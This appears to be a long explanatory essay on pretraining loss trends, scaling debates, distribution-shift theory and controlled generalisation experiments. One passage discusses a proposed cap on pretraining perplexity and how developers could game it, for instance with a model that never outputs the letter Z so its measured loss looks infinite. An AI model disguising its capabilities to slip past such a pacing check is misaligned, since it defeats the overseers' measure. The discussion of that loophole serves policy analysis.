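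Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file instead of the number of tokens would remove this difficulty, so Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies report loss per byte. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports his view that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. The score of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base can be compared with OpenAI's because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its loss is 0.819, which he says is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

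Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out data of this kind. The small test set alone probably doesn't explain the shape, because every model predicts the same tokens. An unusually easy or difficult file would shift all the scores in the same direction, and chance would seldom produce a steady fall of 0.15. A more serious possibility is that the training mix drifted towards this sort of code. Testing the same models on several other kinds of text would help to settle the question.

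OpenAI admits that the dataset's floor is unknown. The recent fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the removable loss if the floor is 0.3, but 58 per cent if it is 0.65, which would leave little more to remove. Pachocki expects further new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower than that.

He also expects that, near the floor, "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". Sinha's arithmetic shows one way this could happen. The general claim is hard to test, because a flat curve would fit both rapid progress and no progress. OpenAI also could not tell from the loss which abilities to expect, since Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at these loss values.

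Google DeepMind researchers add, according to PYMNTS, that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that learns to predict a common mistake in people's writing gets a lower loss. OpenAI's measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, has greatly increased what models can do without lowering the base model's loss.

Pachocki published the numbers partly to propose that companies agree on limits to how low the loss may go until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text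 is infinite. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but might find it harder to judge a strange tokenizer or a different training objective. Larsen et al. still support a limit, and think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

### Why the loss fell in 2026

OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to the automation of its research, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In terms of Hoffmann's formula, the company may have increased the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D or both, and better methods may have changed the constants. One loss per model isn't enough to separate these effects, so the fall isn't evidence that adding more text of the same kind had become more effective.

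*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that does not require a change in the underlying pace of progress. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026 the company finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. It could then apply the accumulated improvements together and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. The next five or six months left time for another very large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

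gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have discussed it. That seems fair. The explanation uses events that people already knew about, and it is compatible with OpenAI's own. If it is right, extending the line of 0.156 a year into the future would be a mistake. A single line from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 falls by roughly 0.04 a year, and that average may be the better guide to OpenAI's long-run pace. Less than a year of results after the bend is too little to decide.

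### Was scaling over?

The flat stretch in OpenAI's record coincided with a public argument about whether larger pretraining runs still worked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) recounts that argument. In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead, because companies were reportedly no longer getting enough in return for more pretraining compute. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

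"Scaling is over" could mean that the loss had stopped falling as models grew, that companies had stopped making their pretraining runs larger, or that the improvement was no longer worth its price. GPT-5 is evidence that OpenAI had paused making its runs larger, and the reception of GPT-4.5 is evidence about value for money. Neither shows that the loss had stopped falling with scale, and OpenAI's loss record suggests it hadn't. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4, and about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which was released in 2026.

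A model that predicts text better can still be a bad product. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. Developers had also found that training a model to reason after pretraining gave improvements comparable to those from more pretraining, with much less computing. As long as that was true, a larger pretraining run was a poor use of chips, even if it would have lowered the loss exactly as predicted.

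OpenAI was also short of chips. Continuing the old trend would have required a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, about 1,700 times as many as Chinchilla used. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 suitable chips at the start of 2025, and that this run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. The company needed the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. You did not expect a new run of that size before 2027.

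Transformer concluded that pretraining had paused rather than ended. The later fall in OpenAI's loss supports that conclusion, though the company may have achieved much of it through better methods rather than larger runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says the new numbers confirm what he had said throughout, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring next to the work on reasoning. He is right that the loss on OpenAI's code was still improving. But he also suggests that some of the gains may come from "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix", and that could lower the loss on code without a general improvement.

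Less than two weeks before OpenAI's post, a panel convened by Stanford University published a gloomier assessment. In its report, the third in the five-yearly AI100 series, the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel finds that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that computing for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning.

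OpenAI's numbers are consistent with the panel's argument, which concerns the supply of text and the price of computing, because a company can lower its loss while both get worse. If research produced most of the 2026 fall in loss, the panel was partly right about where progress would come from. The numbers are evidence against the stronger claim in the headline above Constantin's article, that scaling is "running out of road".

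Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Measuring the returns from data would require a more specific plot, showing the loss of a single network design trained separately on several amounts of fresh text from one fixed mixture. OpenAI could probably produce this curve from the smaller runs that developers use to plan a large one.

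## Theory of distribution shift: what a larger training set can and cannot cover

A learning curve describes error only on the distribution that supplied the test cases. If a help-desk trainee's recordings never include a certain fault, she will keep failing on it however many she hears. That is an extreme case. More often, the new distribution partly overlaps the old one, and theorists have tried to work out how much extra error to expect.

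### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a learner that trains on a source distribution S and then works on a target distribution T. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to serve a new user, whose email is different. For every rule h that the learner could choose, they prove that

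$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of the new user's messages that the filter gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of the current users' messages that it gets wrong.

The divergence d(S,T) measures how far the two distributions differ in ways that matter to this learner. Suppose two filters that the learner could have chosen disagree about 5 per cent of the current users' messages and 25 per cent of the new user's. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap among all pairs of filters available to the learner. It can be estimated without labelling any messages as spam or not spam. Ben-David et al. approximate it by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence.

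The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and the target error for the single rule that makes this sum smallest. If the current users regard gardening newsletters as spam and the new user wants them, no single filter suits everybody, and λ is large.

More source data reduces only the part of the source error that comes from having a limited sample. The numbers in the table are invented, with a best possible source error of 2 per cent and a sampling error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of messages.

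| Labelled source messages | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 10% | 4% | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 2.2% | 10% | 4% | 16.2% |
| 100 million | 2.0% | 10% | 4% | 16.0% |

Training on ten thousand times as many messages lowers the limit by two percentage points, and no number of messages from the same users would bring it below 16 per cent. Adding messages from other kinds of users might do so, because a mixture of sources can be closer to the target distribution than any single source.

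Labelled examples from the target are far more useful than source examples. Ben-David and colleagues calculate the best way to weight source and target data for a simple classifier with 1,600 word features and a divergence typical of their experiments. Once the learner has about 3,130 labelled target examples, the weighting that minimises their bound on target error ignores the source data entirely, even if it is infinite. They saw the same pattern when they classified Amazon reviews of clothing as positive or negative with help from reviews of other products. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, where the source data also shapes the features the network later uses.

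### Where no method can promise success

The bound applies to any rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee success by adjusting to unlabelled messages from the new user.

To see the idea of the proof, imagine that all the training examples are odd numbers, each labelled "no", and that the learner will later have to label even numbers. Every even number might also be a "no", or every one might be a "yes", and both possibilities fit everything the learner can observe. Whatever labels it gives the even numbers, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100 per cent, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many odd numbers it trains on.

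If the learner chooses among rules that split the number line at a single point, the divergence in this example is tiny because the odd and even numbers are closely interleaved. A small divergence is therefore not enough for a guarantee. Every learner can also fail in a second construction, where λ is small but the divergence is large, so a guarantee needs both to be small. Many researchers also assume covariate shift, which means that an input has the same correct label in both domains. This assumption holds for the odd and even numbers, but it doesn't help because no number appears in both sets.

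A popular remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples of a kind that is more common in the target than in the training set. If it rained in 1 per cent of a driver's lessons and it rains on 20 per cent of the days in her new town, each rainy lesson counts 20 times. If she had 1,000 lessons, the ten rainy ones determine a fifth of the result, so the estimate is noisy. If it snows in the new town but never snowed during her lessons, there are no snowy lessons to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such missing coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

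Reweighting can also do harm when the training data cover the target inputs. Suppose a gauge reads from 0 to 100, and in the training data every reading is safe except those between 85 and 95. The learner must choose a single cut-off and count everything below it as safe. Its best choice is 85, which is wrong only for the top 5 per cent of readings. In use, the gauge always reads above 95. If those readings are still safe, the cut-off of 85 is always wrong, and reweighting towards high readings corrects it completely. But if high readings are dangerous on the new machine, the original cut-off is always right, and reweighting makes it always wrong. The learner has the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both cases, so it cannot tell whether reweighting will help.

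Other methods learn features that have the same distribution in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that such features, even combined with low source error, do not ensure success on the target domain.

### The coverage argument

These results can be turned into an argument about open-ended tasks, such as running a small shop:

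1. A training set fixed in advance is a finite sample, and somebody collected it before the system started work.
2. On an open-ended task, the system will meet combinations of circumstances too numerous to sample, events that happen after the collection, and situations that its own actions bring about.
3. Some of these situations are missing from the distribution behind the training set, or have a different frequency there.
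4. More samples from that distribution don't change what it contains.
5. Samples from other distributions cover only the differences that somebody anticipated, and on an open-ended task nobody can anticipate them all.
6. Therefore some distribution shift remains, however large the training set.

None of this implies yet that the system will fail. The second premise also combines three sources of trouble, and some support the conclusion much more strongly than others.

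### More combinations than examples

Suppose fifteen circumstances matter to the shopkeeper, such as the weather, the day of the week and the state of the stockroom, and each has ten possible values. They can combine in 10¹⁵ ways, so a record of a trillion different days would cover at most one combination in a thousand. If a sixteenth circumstance turned out to matter, the same record would cover at most one in ten thousand, and it would have to grow tenfold to regain its old coverage.

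Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when the source and target are very closely related and some simple rule fits the target perfectly. They also find settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

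Still, this is the weakest of the three sources. A combination can be missing from the sample but within the support of the training distribution, as new faults were in Hutter's calculation, and then there is no shift. Shift arises if the way people collect the data makes some combinations rarer in the data than they will be in use, for instance when shops stop keeping records during a flood. A learner also may not need every combination. If the fifteen circumstances affect sales independently of one another, it has only 150 separate effects to learn.

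### A world that changes after collection

A larger training set cannot cover events that happen after the data is collected. Some of these events bring new inputs, such as questions about a product that wasn't yet on sale. Others change the right answer to an old question.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about opening hours, and the shop then changes its hours, which changes the correct answer to 30 per cent of the questions. If customers keep asking the same questions, any rule that gives each question one fixed answer must get each of those questions wrong either before or after the change. Its error rates before and after the change therefore add up to at least 30 per cent, so λ is at least 0.30. Training on more old conversations would only make the chatbot more confident in the old hours.

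The problem disappears if the chatbot also receives the current timetable as input, because a single rule ("read the timetable") is then correct in both periods. Whether a fixed model fails when the world changes therefore depends partly on the information it receives when it is used. Retraining also helps, but the new training set has a cutoff date too.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A system's own actions can also cause distribution shift. Take a program that learns to drive by imitating recordings of an expert. The expert keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the road from there. If the program steers too far to the left, the car ends up at the edge of the road, a position that was rare in the training data, so the program is more likely to make another mistake.

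*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the number of mistakes a program can make when its errors lead it into situations that the expert it imitates does not get into. Let ε be the program's error rate in the expert's situations, and T the number of steps in the task. If the program always stayed in those situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average. In the situations it actually gets into, the worst-case limit on the average is T²ε, because the program has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can cause mistakes on up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the average is 0.1 mistakes in the expert's situations, and the limit is 10 in the program's own.

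The limit grows with the square of T, and in some problems the number of mistakes does too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula by Kääriäinen for a system that uses each output to predict the next. The formula applies when a wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse the first. The table shows the formula's values for an error rate of 0.001.

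| Steps | Mistakes on the expert's states | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the program trains on the recordings. Then the program drives, and the expert notes what she would have done in each situation it reached. The program retrains on all the data, and the cycle repeats for many rounds. After a few rounds, the training set includes the view from the verge and how the expert would steer back to the road.

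If some rule fits all the collected data with an error rate of ε, the extra cost after enough rounds is at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the task. Here u is the most a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road she recovers in a few steps, so u is perhaps 3 and uTε is 0.3 in the example above. On a cliff road a single mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, so u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

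Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track that floats in space. When the learner trained only on a human expert's laps, more laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner trained only on these demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, where the expert had never been.

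Both learners in the racing game used the same simple linear controller. Someone who had seen only the flat learning curve for the expert's laps might well have blamed the controller and switched to a bigger one. But the learner trained on those laps needed a different kind of data, which nobody could have collected before the program started to drive. DAgger solves this problem by giving up the training set fixed in advance, so its success supports the coverage argument. It also needs an expert who is available throughout training and a setting where crashes do little harm.

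### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change how other people behave. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the bank's model underestimates their risk.

Their simplest mathematical example, a biased coin, can be adapted to this bank with invented numbers. If the bank charged everyone the same interest, 70 per cent of a risky group and 30 per cent of a safe group would default. For each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 per cent, the higher interest adds a quarter of a point to the actual risk, and for each point below 50 per cent, lower interest subtracts a quarter of a point. The bank trains its first model on data from before it used predictions, and retrains after each round of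 loans.

| Model | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults once the bank uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.25% |
| Third | 76.25% | 76.56% |

A larger archive of old loans would only have made the estimate of 70 per cent more precise. Retraining brings the prediction and the outcome together at 76.67 per cent, a point that Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. But the stable model doesn't have the lowest loss. A model that predicted 90 per cent for the risky group and 10 per cent for the safe one would move the actual rates to 80 and 20 per cent. Its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, although its predictions would be ten points off. The error would be lower because borrowers would become easier to predict, but the risky ones would also default more often.

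Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. If a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it empty. The next model then predicts a clear road, everyone takes it, and there is a jam. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function meets two mathematical conditions (smoothness and strong convexity) and people react weakly enough to changes in the model. Neural networks generally violate the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover them. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes a convergence result for generative models trained partly on their own output, which holds if that output is a small enough share of each new training set.

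### Open-endedness and big worlds

The coverage argument depends on tasks being open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness formally, using a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

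To define novelty, let ℓ(t, T) be the loss on the artifact produced at time T for an observer who stopped learning at time t. The sequence is novel if, for every such t and T, there is a later time T′ at which

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact is harder to predict. A sequence is learnable if an observer who studies more of it gets better at predicting what comes next. A stream of random numbers is not learnable, since studying it longer doesn't help.

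Suppose the artifacts are a shop's daily problems and the observer is a pretrained model, which stopped learning when its training ended. If the sequence of problems is open-ended, then by definition the model's loss on it keeps reaching new highs. This version of the coverage argument doesn't establish whether a particular shop's problems are open-ended, which is a factual matter. The definition also doesn't require the loss to rise by much. For example, losses of 1.0, 1.1, 1.11, 1.111 and so on keep increasing forever but never reach 1.12.

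*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for AI systems that produce novelty. It places many current systems, such as language models with an added memory, between a static model and a fully open-ended one. A model with such a memory is also a better observer, because it can still learn somewhat after training ends.

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose the big world hypothesis, which is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than any agent that has to act in it. The agent is too small to represent everything that matters, even with unlimited data, so it has to rely on approximations and keep revising them. A taxi driver in a huge city, for example, might do better to learn the district she is working in this month than to memorise every street badly. The hypothesis is about which problems are common,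 and it could be false for a narrow task. Where it holds, an agent has reason to keep learning even if somebody could collect a complete training set.

### Does the remaining shift matter?

It is fairly easy to accept that some shift will remain, but harder to conclude that the system will therefore fail, because there are several objections to that inference.

One reply to these results is that the theorems describe worst cases. In the Amazon experiments, the estimated divergence between book and DVD reviews was so large that the upper bound on target error was worse than guessing. A bound that high guarantees nothing useful, but the classifier could still do well. Similarly, the impossibility proofs use true labels chosen to make a given learner fail, and real tasks are seldom so unfavorable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation to new domains clearly works in practice, for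 people and animals as well as machines. This reply is right about what the theorems prove, but it gives no reason to expect success in any particular case.

A learned rule may also hold far outside the training data. A network that has learned to add can add numbers longer than any it has seen. But the data may not determine which rule the network learns. If no number in the training sums has more than ten digits, the rules "add the numbers" and "add only the last ten digits of each number" fit the data equally well. A billion more such sums would not distinguish the two rules, so which one the network learns depends on its design and how it is trained. Experiments are needed to show whether networks tend to find the rule that generalises.

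For language models, the most interesting reply to the impossibility theorems is that broad pretraining may teach a model to adapt from its context. The theorems assume that the learner has no labelled examples from the target distribution, but a prompt can supply some. If an accountant shows a model five invoices that she has classified under her firm's own system, the model has information that no older text contained. Pretraining on varied text might make it good at using such examples, because many documents introduce their own conventions and then follow them. A new task could then be outside the training distribution even though the skill of learning new tasks from context is well within it.

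If this is right, missing data is much less closely linked to failure. But the model has to receive the useful information before it makes a serious mistake, and it must have learned to use that kind of information. The program that got stuck against an obstacle in Super Mario had the obstacle in its input, but it hadn't learned in training how to get past it.

Some distribution shifts are harmless, and some even reduce the error rate. A help desk that gets 1 per cent of easy calls and 20 per cent of hard calls wrong has an overall error rate of 2.9 per cent if 10 per cent of its calls are hard. If the share of hard calls falls to 5 per cent, the distribution has shifted, and the error rate drops to about 2 per cent. The divergence in Ben-David's bound partly allows for harmless shifts, because it excludes any difference between the domains that doesn't affect how often the available rules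 disagree.

A training set cannot fully cover an open-ended task, most clearly when the system's own actions affect which situations it faces next. To show that a particular system will fail, one must also show that the uncovered situations are common or harmful enough to matter, that the system's rule gives the wrong answer in them, and that the system can't discover the error in time.

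## Experiments in which the training distribution is known exactly

When a model trained on web text answers an unusual question correctly, outsiders can seldom tell whether it worked the answer out or its training text contained something very similar. Some researchers therefore generate every training example themselves from a few rules, in simple settings such as balls in a simulator or strings of letters. They then know exactly which cases lie inside the training distribution and what the right answers are outside it.

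In a miniature world, researchers can also vary volume (the number of training examples) independently of breadth (the variety of situations the examples come from). The two usually grow together when developers collect more text.

### Balls outside the trained range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn the laws of motion from videos. They simulated a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball with some sideways speed falling under gravity. Each video had 32 frames. The network received the first three, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames and compared them with the true ones.

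In training, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4. For each kind of motion, the researchers trained networks with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The extra videos came from the same ranges, so they did not broaden the training distribution.

Inside those ranges, scale worked very well. On the constant-speed task, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network trained on the fewest videos to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network trained on the most. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so there was almost nothing left to improve.

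The tests outside the ranges used balls that were smaller or larger than any in training, slower than 0.8 or faster than 4.5. On these tests, the same 310-million-parameter network had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the ranges. More videos didn't reliably reduce the error. As the dataset grew a hundredfold, the middle-sized network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A network with 456 million parameters did no better.

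The networks failed to learn the simple rule that a ball keeps its speed. Further tests suggest that they instead matched each new case to a similar one from training, and that colour counted for more in the match than size, speed or shape. Kang and colleagues trained a network on speeds between 2.5 and 4 and then showed it slower balls, which it tended to speed up. When they added mirror-image videos to the training set, some slow balls reversed direction partway through, perhaps because a video of a ball going the other way was the closest match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network that received a blue ball turned it into a blue square, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this sort.

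### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested models on new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed a red ball and four objects, chosen from eight types including jars, bars and a standing stick, falling and knocking into one another. Of the 70 possible sets of four types, the researchers kept ten for testing and made 100,000 videos for each set they used in training. Ten people then judged whether the models' videos looked physically possible.

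| Parameters | Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Scale clearly helped, but the sixty sets came with ten times as many videos as the six, so breadth and volume rose together. Kang and colleagues credit breadth. That is plausible, because the network trained on six sets already did well on new videos of those sets, so it probably had enough videos. But the experiment can't rule out a contribution from volume.

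*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used simple images to separate the effect of more training data from the effect of more varied data. The networks had to name two attributes of each picture, such as the colour and shape of an object. If each attribute has n possible values, there are n² combinations, and the training set shows each value in k of them. With ten colours, ten shapes and k = 2, the network sees 20 of the 100 combinations. Accuracy on the unseen combinations improved when the training set included more values and more combinations, but not when it only added pictures of the same combinations.

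Their explanation concerns how a network represents a picture internally, as a long list of numbers, or vector. Suppose the vector for a picture is the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. Then

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} = u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}}$$

and a network that has seen the three pictures on the right can work out the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation has this additive form, two combinations per value are enough for it to get every other combination right. But their networks developed the additive form only when the training data were highly varied. With little variety, they relied on accidental features of the pictures.

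### Two steps with letters

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied this method using short strings of letters and two basic operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so CAKE becomes PNXR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so CAKE becomes AKEC. Each problem consists of two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the final one.

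On pairs of operations that had occurred in training, the models got every problem right. On new pairs, they did much worse:

| Pairs in training | New pair | Correct intermediate steps | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

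In the second row, the correct answer is the original string, because rotating twice by 13 places returns every letter to where it started. The model got this wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that it follows the most similar pair from training, so after correctly writing PNXR it would shift the letters instead of rotating them again. In the third row, the final answers are right only because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. When the researchers used a third operation for which order does matter, the final answers were no longer right.

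Similarly, models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the problems with three or five letters, and they often added or dropped letters to make the length four.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound much like Ben-David's, and here too, adding training examples does not change the term for the difference between the distributions. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, that term alone exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is consistent with the failures in the table but does not predict them.

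The word "mirage" also seems too strong for a failure that was so easy to repair. Fine-tuning a model on a small proportion of data from the new pair, about 0.015 per cent, was generally enough for it to learn the pair. And two operations make just four pairs, so even the broadest training set in the table contained only three, which is very little from which to learn that operations can be combined freely.

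### Good predictions of orbits without gravity

A network may also have to answer a new kind of question about familiar cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

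The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. When a comparison model received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

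The comparison may be a little unfair, because the positions may not have contained enough information to determine the force. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on that mass. Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

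A more likely reason is that the network didn't need a law of gravity to predict positions. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board often matched those on the true board exactly. The network had kept the information it needed to predict moves but lost some other information about the board.

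The ten million solar systems had widely varied orbits, but the network was pretrained only to predict where each planet goes next. The experiment doesn't show what it would have learned from pretraining on many different tasks.

### Enough variety to learn a method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks in pretraining and got a much more encouraging result. Each task resembles predicting the total on a shop's next receipt. The shop sells eight products at prices you don't know, and you see up to sixteen earlier receipts, each with the quantities bought and a slightly wrong total. Each new shop has new prices, so it is a new task. The network gets the receipts only in its prompt.

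There are two good methods. If you know the price lists of all the shops in training, you can check how well each list fits the receipts and average the lists, giving more weight to those that fit better:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_i p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

Here w_i is the price list of the ith shop, x_j holds the quantities on the jth receipt, y_j is its total and σ² is the variance of the errors. This is the best possible method for shops seen in training, because a few receipts are enough to identify the shop. For a new shop, it gives a blend of the training shops' prices.

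The other method ignores the remembered lists and estimates the prices from the receipts alone:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

X is the table of quantities (one row per receipt), y is the column of totals, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, and it works for any shop whose prices come from the same bell curve as the training prices.

The researchers pretrained small transformers on 128 million sequences of examples and varied how many different tasks the sequences came from. With up to about 64 tasks, a network's errors closely matched those of the first method, and it did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, its errors became more like those of the second method. With enough tasks, it performed nearly as well as possible on tasks it had never seen, although it could have achieved a lower pretraining loss by memorizing the pretraining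 tasks.

Adding more sequences per task had opposite effects depending on the number of tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, it pushed the network towards the first method, which works badly on new tasks. With more than roughly 33,000, it pushed the network towards ridge regression and improved its predictions on new tasks.

The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" are new in that none of them occurred in pretraining, but their coefficients came from the same bell curve as those of the pretraining tasks. Success on them doesn't show that the network could handle tasks whose coefficients are a hundred times larger.

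### Does scale help with recombination?

In July 2025, Redhardt, Akram and Schug reported in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that increasing the amount of data and the size of the model is enough for standard neural networks to learn to recombine the parts of their tasks. The result held for several ways of encoding the tasks. They first gave the paper a more confident title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

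According to the abstract of *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, scaling works "as long as the training distribution sufficiently covers the task space", so more examples of a few combinations may not be enough. This fits the shop problem, where more data helped with new tasks only after the network had seen enough different tasks.

Redhardt's team and Uselis's team also found similar structure inside the networks that succeed. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that when recombination works, a linear formula can recover the separate parts of a task from the network's internal activity. That would be easy if the network represented each combination as a sum of its parts. The paper also reports that its measure of how well the parts can be recovered is correlated with failures of image generators to combine concepts they know.

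*COGITAO* (2025), by contrast, tested models of 1 million, 5 million and 25 million parameters on visual puzzles and found that the larger ones were not significantly better at new combinations. However, every model trained on 100,000 examples, whereas Redhardt's team increased data as well as model size. If those examples covered too few combinations, they could have held back the larger models as much as the smaller ones.

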